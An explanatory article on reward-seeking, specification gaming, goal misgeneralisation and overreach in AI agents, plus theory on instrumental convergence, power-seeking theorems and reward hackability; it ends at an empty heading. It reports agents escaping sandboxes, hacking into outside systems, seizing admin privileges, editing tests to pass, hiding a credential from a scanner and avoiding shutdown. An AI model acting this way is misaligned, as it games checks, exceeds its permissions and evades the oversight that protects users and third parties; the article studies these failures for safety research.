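# Reward-seeking and goal-directed overreach in AI agents

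## What reward-seeking and overreach are, and how they differ

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and runs in a loop. A language model alone only takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, usually called a harness, that reads the model's output, runs any command in it and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The command might open a file, search the web or send an email. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A person supplies the goal, and the model works out the steps. Developers often confine the commands to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no access to anything outside.

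Much of an agent's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the outputs that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests on code, another model that reads the answer, or a person. RL reinforces whatever behaviour preceded a high score, including behaviour nobody intended. An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 describes an example from the company's own training runs. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original; it could only feed inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a weakness that let it write files where the hidden library was stored, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. The copy earned a positive reward, and training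 reinforced the behaviour.

### A wrong score and a wrong lesson

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they score a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy objective while defeating its purpose. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

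Going in circles was the best strategy under the scoring the agent was given. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to the points awarded along the way. Such bonuses make learning easier, but they can change which strategy is best unless they meet a mathematical condition (roughly, that they cancel out over a closed loop).

Many people call this reward hacking, but the post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the term has more than one meaning. People use it when training rewards something the developers did not want. The resulting behaviour need not look like cheating. For example, if the reward slightly favours the word "genuinely", the model learns to overuse it. People also use the term for gaming a particular task, which a model can learn even when the reward has no flaw, for instance from training on documents about reward hacking.

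An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal.

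Their formal definition compares two ways to account for the path τ that an agent takes in the new setting. The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each optimise some reward function. The quantity p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over "devices", policies that the definition does not assume to be optimising anything. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its paths,

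p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The agent fails, but its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than blundering. An agent that fell into the first pit would also fail, but that would be a failure of capability.

The agents went for the coin much more often when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. Varying the coin's position helps because "run right" and "get the coin" then earn different rewards.

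### Reward-seeking

Neither the boat agent nor the coin agent had any notion of a grader, but a language model trained on text about machine learning can have one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. "Belief" here need only mean information in the model that changes what it does. The paper explicitly excludes the boat agent. That agent collected reward very efficiently, but nothing suggests that it represented the process that gave out the reward.

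One of their transcripts, which they describe as cherry-picked, shows the difference. A user asks for an odd number, but metadata attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A checkpoint from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, disregards the user's request and gives an even number.

Under this definition, the grader can be a scoring program in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use, whereas earlier writers mostly meant only the training reward. Reward-seeking also comes in degrees and varies with the setting, so a model might attend to the user in ordinary chat and to the grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. The definition applies whatever the model's reason for tracking the grader. A model may seek approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or to serve some other aim, such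 as avoiding modification (instrumental reward-seeking). Thinking about the grader does not by itself make a model reward-seeking, since it can reason about how its work will be scored and still do what the user wanted.

Varying the training environments fixed the coin agent, but it may not work here. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward in every training environment, so training doesn't penalise it.

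### Overreach and persistence

An agent overreaches when it knowingly goes beyond what it has permission to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, asks in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026): "How far beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries did the agent knowingly go?" The report's examples include breaking out of sandboxes, circumventing safeguards and using resources that the agent was not meant to have. An agent that deletes the wrong folder through a typing error has done damage but has not overreached, because it did not knowingly exceed its permission.

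METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, scores deception separately, based on the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide what it did. The two often occur together (25 of the 44 incidents have elements of both), but an agent can break a rule and report it frankly. The catalogue excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

Finally, persistence means trying new routes to an objective after a block, when the agent could have stopped or asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares a new long-running model with its predecessors. When earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they would stop and return to the user. The new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Persistence is also most of what makes such a model useful. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine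 autonomy* describes both that summer's rogue-agent stories and a mathematical advance that Anthropic's Claude made without overstepping its permissions. Claude reached it after 650 failed ideas, with a human overseer who mostly typed encouragement.

### The categories cross

Specification gaming means raising a score without serving its purpose, while overreach means acting beyond the agent's permissions. An agent can do either without the other. The boat, for example, gamed its score without acting outside the game. Among language models, the review *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which edited a file of tests so that its code would pass them. The task had supplied that file, so the agent arguably bypassed no restriction, but its edit made the tests worthless. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it finds in training is looking up answers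 on public websites or in a project's version history. It concedes that the line between cheating and an acceptable shortcut is hard to draw, because people often want a clever agent to find shortcuts.

Overreach with no grader in view is just as easy to find. In one case outside any test, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. According to Axios, the assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Whether this meets the strict definition depends on whether the assistant recognized that the place belonged to someone else. OpenAI describes another case from a test of its new monitoring, in which it replayed internal tasks where a model had misbehaved before. The model noticed that a computing resource was missing, started logging in to other machines under its owner's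 name, and tried without success to reach machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this behavior. The monitoring missed the incident, which OpenAI rated as low in severity.

Some acts are both reward-seeking and overreach, such as the copied software library, where the agent went outside its bounds to get the answer that earned the score.

### Four explanations for one act

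When an agent has clearly gone too far, at least four explanations can fit. Another incident that OpenAI reported is useful for comparing them. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's long-running model worked on it with instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the contest's own rules, entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the public code on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, got out and opened the pull request.

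The most ordinary explanation is that the model forgot an instruction or resolved a conflict between two instructions wrongly. This explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. A model can also be given wrong information about its situation. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, cites tests in which Anthropic told agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking. In the speedrun case, though, a misreading explains the choice of GitHub better than it explains the hour spent on the sandbox, unless the model mistook the block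 for a malfunction.

A trained habit of finishing tasks explains that hour more easily. Large training runs contain broken tasks, and RL rewards whatever gets around the problem. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular "updated" time, although the site gave it no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a positive reward. After enough episodes like that, a model may treat any barrier as part of the job without considering a grader, much as the coin agent ran right regardless of the coin.

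A reward-seeking agent would open the same pull request because of what it believes about scoring. The contest counts pull requests as entries, so the agent would reason that whoever grades the run will probably look for one. OpenAI mentions no such reasoning in its account, but the pull request is consistent with it.

The upload could also have been a step towards a longer-run goal that access to the outside world, or influence there, would serve. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but the upload had already influenced other entrants, who saw the method and built on it. One of them was Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. A model with such a goal might have wanted this result, but the same thing happens when anyone posts a good idea in a public contest. Taking access to finish the current task is different from taking it for use beyond that task. Zhu makes a similar point about the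 summer's best-known break-in. In his view, the agents did not "want power" and took access and resources as a means to solving the test problems.

All four explanations are consistent with the same record on GitHub, so outward behaviour alone seldom separates them. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in the coin experiment, where the agent's behaviour fitted both "run right" and "run to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. The problem is worse for reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

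A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. OpenAI reports that a model split an access credential into fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. This rules out an innocent misunderstanding about the scanner, but leaves open whether the model acted out of habit, to satisfy a grader or in pursuit of a more distant goal. Models can also act on beliefs they never write down, and Højmark and colleagues note that the reasoning often does not map cleanly onto the final action. Better evidence comes from changing one thing, such as what the model believes about its grader, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For real incidents, METR wants investigators to also examine the training runs to find out whether RL had reinforced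 the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Why cyber tests are an unusual sample

The question became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. These tests, though, are an unusual sample of how agents behave. OpenAI (2026) explained that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, that the models had been made less likely to refuse cyber requests, and that the company had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most the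 models could do. The agents had been told to hack, and they overreached by choosing a target outside the test. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and says that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation can drop more than a hundredfold under the system prompt and harness of the ordinary ChatGPT product. That figure is OpenAI's own, and it describes how often the behaviour appears under one set of conditions, not where the behaviour came from. The copied library and the altered timestamp both date from training, on tasks that did not call for hacking.

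## Theory: does pursuing almost any goal lead to seeking power?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources and continued operation. If the thesis is right, competent pursuit of almost any goal pushes agents towards actions like breaking out of a sandbox to finish a task, so these actions need no special explanation such as test hacking. The idea predates language-model agents, and the case for it rests on arguments and proofs about idealised agents.

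### The argument from usefulness

Steve Omohundro set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The argument starts with an agent that has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and that chooses actions by predicting which will best achieve it. Whatever the goal is, the agent will usually achieve more if it keeps running. Stuart Russell's example is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it has been switched off. The agent will also usually achieve more if nobody changes its goal. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it can predict that fewer will be made if someone changes it to want only a few. Money, computing power, information and better reasoning help with most goals too. Marvin Minsky imagined a program that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis,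 a mathematical conjecture, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. So an agent that can work all this out will try to survive, protect its goal and gather resources, unless something else it cares about gives it a reason not to.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of them count as seeking power, since survival, resources and information all help an agent achieve its goals.

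In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the argument that AI systems may seek power relies on power being useful, not on AI systems resembling humans. He is answering the common objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems won't share that history. He takes another version of the objection more seriously, which is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that don't seek power, and developers who do try may find it fairly easy.

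The argument still has a gap. Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims, calling the first goal realisation and the second goal pursuit. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that goal pursuit is still too weak to support the catastrophic conclusion some people draw from it. Most people pursue some money, but very few pursue control of the world. The catastrophic conclusion requires showing that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

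### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to replace the informal argument with a proof. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of RL, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action that takes it, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. γ acts as a time horizon, since an agent with γ near 0 looks only at the next step and one with γ near 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

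Write V\*_R(s, γ) for the most discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s if R were its goal. The power of the state is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E_R is an average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. In words, a state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there at a goal picked at random.

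Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which leads only back to itself, has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one neighbouring state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

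Turner and colleagues use symmetry to show that agents tend to seek power in this sense. Suppose a path forks, and the right-hand branch offers everything the left-hand branch does, under different labels, and perhaps something more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right gives a reward function that makes right better. Each left-favouring reward function has its own right-favouring partner, so among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. In the paper, "most" means only this, and the tendency in its title is a tendency across those shuffles.

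In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, A, and the second leads to a room from which the agent can go on to B or C. The agent's goal gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give the 10 to A and four give it to B or C. If all six are equally likely, an agent that always gets its favourite outcome takes the second door two times in three. With one outcome behind the first door and 99 behind the second, it takes the second door 99 times in 100. It would do so even if it placed no value on having options, because nearly all the outcomes that could be its favourite are behind that door.

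This result depends entirely on the assumption about goals. If the designers had made it 90 percent likely that A was the best outcome, the agent would take the first door nine times in ten, however many outcomes were behind the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every shuffle the same weight, though people are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward bad power-seeking.

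Their broadest theorem is about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the agent's end point, meaning the state or loop of states in which it remains for good. Suppose that one set of end points contains a relabelled copy of another, and that neither set shares states with the remaining end points. Then at least as many shuffles of the rewards make it optimal to finish in the larger set as in the smaller. Shutdown is a single end point, so when the agent can reach several others, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's score.

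The definition of power does not guarantee this result. Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3, when rewards are uniform random numbers) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The theorem also doesn't show that power-seeking agents would come into conflict with people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, takes power away from others. Their results assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, and they point out that real agents seldom do either.

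### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The result covers any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, which could be a reward function or even an arbitrary number. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if shuffling the setting can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. Suppose each setting that produces A has n different shuffles that produce B, and no two of those A settings can be shuffled into the same B setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. If one door leads to a single outcome and a second door leads to 99, n is 99, so at least 99 times as many settings lead to choosing the second door as the first.

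One of the paper's examples is a procedure whose setting is a whole number from one to six. It chooses A if the number is one and B otherwise, so it chooses B under five of the six settings. The theorem applies to this procedure even though the procedure doesn't want anything. The theorem is about how many settings lead to each choice, and it doesn't establish which setting a developer will choose or what goes on inside the system. It doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses A under every setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

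Turner and Tadepalli connect their argument to AI by speculating that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach an agent whatever task they choose. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent collects keys, swords and other items from many rooms. An early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the items could not send its agent elsewhere. A later method, Go-Explore, can search the whole level. If an agent trained with Go-Explore stays in the first room because it values keys most, swapping the values of keys and swords will send it out for a sword. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

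The result also depends on whether the setting assigns values to moves or to final outcomes. Suppose the agent in the first room has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the setting assigns values directly to moves, then under most settings one of the other four is best, and the agent dies. If it assigns values to final outcomes, the ladder is best under most settings, because most outcomes require being alive. Power-seeking appears only in the second case. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by the value of the move itself less worrying, though also less useful. A permission rule such as "Do not write outside this folder" is a constraint on moves, and an agent that gave it enough weight would follow it even where breaking it led to better outcomes.

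Neither paper addresses which goals training makes likely. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training. They assume that the agent learns some reward function, not necessarily the one it was trained on, and consider only reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal, which they call training-compatible goals. In the coin game, for example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible ones.

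Now suppose the agent must choose between shutting down and carrying on in a new situation, where it can't reach any of the states it saw in training. Its training rewards don't depend on the values of the unfamiliar states it can reach, so any shuffle of those values gives another compatible goal. Suppose also that there are n states the agent could keep returning to if it carried on. Whenever a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of any one of the n states gives a goal for which carrying on is better. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least nine in ten when n is 9.

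A state counts among the n only if the agent is patient enough that its expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted, is greater than one. If the agent can reach a state on its second step and stay there for good, γ must exceed 1/2. If it can't get there until its tenth step, γ must exceed about 0.82. Fewer states count for a less patient agent, so the proof guarantees less about it.

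Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to test them. The uniform draw looks the least realistic, because it means training has no effect on how an agent values anything it hasn't seen. The coin experiments suggest otherwise, because once the coin's position varied a little in training, the values an agent had learned in familiar places could carry over to unfamiliar ones. They may not carry over the way developers want, but they don't look random.

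### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to theorems of this kind, and his 2026 paper develops three against the original theorem. The first is that the theorem proves the wrong thing, because it concerns avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already doing something its operators want to stop. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the broader claim that agents will gather resources at the expense of people. Their definition of power also applies whatever the agent's goals are, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales counts as seeking power when it puts itself in a better position to do so.

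The second challenge is a thought experiment that Thorstad calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If agents would behave that way, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for developers. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the states are much alike, then the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to its behaviour. In the door example, splitting outcome A into 200 nearly identical rooms cuts the second door's share from 99 in 100 to about one in three.

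A partial solution is to count two outcomes as distinct only if the goals that training might plausibly produce would value them differently. An agent that is off would then have roughly one possible outcome and a running agent would have many, so shutdown remains special. But this requires an assumption about which goals training produces, and the theorems were attractive largely because they seemed not to need one.

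Thorstad's third challenge is to that assumption. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if those values were shuffled may be irrelevant to how it behaves. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

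This is convincing against anyone who treats an agent's goals as random, but Thorstad's alternative is also an empirical bet. He thinks that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, and he cites the moral understanding of language models as support. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That shows the model knew the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent does in the middle of a task. The OpenAI model that split a credential into fragments to get it past a security scanner did so even though it understood well enough what the scanner was for.

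J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" challenges the thesis in a different way. As Thorstad and Tarsney report his argument, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent, and he finds in his formal work that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he denies that this amounts to seeking power in any troubling sense. Disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that deriving problematic power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what the agent is like and what it wants.

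His point about other agents is a good objection to the step from "more options" to "more control over people", because in the theorems other people are just part of the environment. The objection is weaker for an agent with fewer goals that depend on willing partners, since it loses less by pushing people aside.

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the thesis. He finds the RL theorems too narrow, since they assume particular kinds of goals (discounted sums of rewards) and environments. He uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite set of final outcomes. His agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. To model complete ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. Two of his conditions on the draw are that swapping the values of outcomes doesn't change how likely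 a utility function is, and that every region of possible utility functions has some chance of being drawn. This is the door assumption again, but Tarsney explicitly uses the distribution to represent what an observer doesn't know, not to describe how training works.

On these terms, Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this fact often has little predictive value. He proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent can have either a lot of computing power with no internet access or very little computing power with full access. Each option lets the agent do things the other doesn't, so knowing that it will seek power isn't enough to predict its choice without also knowing its goal.

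He argues that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the door example, if the second door leads to every outcome, including A, then an agent does no worse by going through it, whatever its goal. The argument then no longer depends on all goals being equally likely, but it still assumes that going through the door has no drawbacks.

### When seeking power would pay

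Carlsmith now thinks his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. Almost any agent has some incentive to seek power, but what matters is whether seeking it is the best choice overall, given everything the agent cares about and its other options. In an essay on AI power-seeking, he sorts the conditions for it into three groups.

The first concerns agency. The AI has to be able to search for plans and choose among them. Its behaviour in the given case also has to come from such a plan, since a language model may be able to plan but produce outputs without doing so. It has to stick to the plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers have to include one that involves seeking power.

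The second group concerns the AI's motivation. The AI must care at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough to both gain power and use it. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into extra computing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time.

The last group concerns incentives. His illustration is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it on the run, and on how much she minds lying and stealing. It depends too on how bad it would be to get caught, and on how content she is with her job. A rough way to write the condition is

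p(G − C) − (1 − p)L > N,

where p is her estimate of the chance of success, G the value of what she would gain, C her aversion to what she would have to do to get it, L her aversion to failing, and N the value of her best honest alternative. Instrumental convergence only implies that G is usually above zero.

An aversion to the second door shows how much the other terms can matter. Suppose the three outcomes have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent dislikes going through the second door by an amount c. The chance that it goes through anyway is 2/3 − c + c³/3. At c = 0.2, a fifth of the whole range of values, this chance falls from 67 percent to 47 percent, below half. The same aversion matters much less when the door leads to many more outcomes. With 99 behind it, the chance falls only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

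Carlsmith reads the classic argument in a similar way. Much of that literature imagined a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Then p is close to 1, so L hardly matters. C also shrinks, because the system can probably find a route it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to make the system seek it. Without that extreme advantage, all the terms matter again. Developers can then work on both the AI's motives and its options, much as societies discourage theft by teaching children that it is wrong and by locking doors.

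*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier piece by Carlsmith, applies the same analysis to milder behaviour such as interfering with shutdown or gathering moderate amounts of resources. He adds that an AI is trying to take over only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. This requirement helps in interpreting incidents, because by the same test, an agent that ends up with broad access as a side effect of a plan it chose for other reasons wasn't seeking that access.

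All these terms are the AI's own estimates, which can be wrong. An agent that greatly overrates its chances may try a hopeless plan, just as people attempt robberies that were never going to work. It may also collect access because access has usually been useful, without planning to use it or estimating p at all. This second behaviour falls outside Carlsmith's framework, which is about plans, but an observer would still see an agent acquiring more than its task required. A clumsy or pointless grab for access therefore shows neither that the agent wasn't seeking power nor that it had a coherent long-term goal. But it does weaken the comforting inference that an AI won't seek power until it has a realistic way of succeeding.

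### A bounded task and a short horizon

The theory predicts least about large-scale power-seeking when an agent has a defined task and limited time, as most agents do today. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state. If rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, this agent has no tendency to prefer the path with more options, because it ignores any rewards those options could bring later. Their broadest theorem instead assumes an unlimited future. Krakovna and Kramar's fraction shrinks as the agent becomes less patient. Carlsmith also thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short to give even a very capable agent a reason to acquire resources on a large scale, though he makes an exception for tasks such as helping a company grow over five years.

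The argument for expecting an agent to seek access for the task itself is much simpler. When something blocks the permitted route, access that opens another is useful to the agent. This follows from the particular task, so the argument doesn't require counting possible goals. The OpenAI agent that took control of its machine to change a post's timestamp was in this position. Any planner with the goal of changing the timestamp might do the same if it gave the boundary too little weight. Instrumental convergence implies that access is useful, but it doesn't establish how much weight an agent will give the boundary, or what it will put up with or break to get access.

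A bounded goal also implies a stopping point. Until the post shows the right time, the agent has some reason to avoid shutdown and keep control of the machine. Afterwards it has none, and it never has a reason to gather access that the task can't use. Taking the privileges, using them once and stopping would fit the bounded goal, but keeping them after finishing, or spending effort to extend them, would suggest a longer-term goal or a habit of collecting access.

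However, an agent given a ten-minute task may still have long-term motives. Carlsmith warns that an AI could learn to care about outcomes with no time limit, even if nobody intended it to. For example, it could learn a version of "be harmless" that includes preventing harm in the distant future. Whether real agents have such motives depends on what training has instilled in them, and the theorems take an agent's motives as given.

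## Theory: why stronger optimisation exploits a flawed objective

The power-seeking theorems do not assume a particular goal. Another line of theory concerns what happens as an agent gets better at raising its score on a flawed proxy objective. This explains specification gaming directly, and it explains overreach when the objective lacks a limit on what the agent may do.

### When a proxy is hackable

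Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start with two reward functions, a true one that captures what the designers want and a proxy that stands in for it. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

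In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. The definition requires only that such a change exists, even if training would never make it.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix the bugs in a program, and its designers are considering two proxies. One is the percentage of tests that pass at the end. The other gives 100 points for fixing every bug and 0 for anything less. The scores below are invented.

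| Policy | True score | Tests passed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix half the bugs | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Fix all the bugs | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Delete the failing tests | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Under the tests-passed proxy, fixing all the bugs instead of half raises both the proxy and the true score. Switching from fixing all the bugs to deleting the failing tests raises the proxy from 90 to 100 but lowers the true score from 90 to 10, so this proxy is hackable. The all-or-nothing proxy is cruder, since it gives a half-finished job and a deleted test the same score. But the definition allows ties, and no switch among these three policies raises this proxy while lowering the true score, so it is not hackable here.

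This safety disappears once the agent can choose between behaviours at random. Suppose it fixes all the bugs 10 percent of the time and deletes the failing tests the other 90 percent. Its all-or-nothing score averages 10, which beats the 0 it would get for always fixing half the bugs. Its true score averages 18, down from 60.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, if neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Random policies fill the space between the deterministic ones, and if two weighted sums don't order all policies the same way, they rank some pair of policies in that space in opposite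 orders. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

If the agent has a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a useful proxy that ties some of them and reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition that the original proof relied on but the theorem didn't state. It also applies the definition to an agent's predictions about its environment. An agent with a correct reward can still rank a bad policy above a good one if it is wrong about what its actions will do. In this setting, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists.

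Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. In the table, the all-or-nothing proxy is hackable, yet an agent that maximised it would fix every bug. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead considers proxies that correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. It counts optimising such a proxy as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. If the base policy usually fixes about half the bugs, optimising the all-or-nothing score produces a better policy, and optimising the share of tests passed produces a far worse one.

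The strict theorem still rules out a reward for a narrow task that stays safe however the agent's policy changes. Such a reward is hackable if it is treated as a proxy for everything else people care about.

### Goodhart's law and the over-optimisation curve

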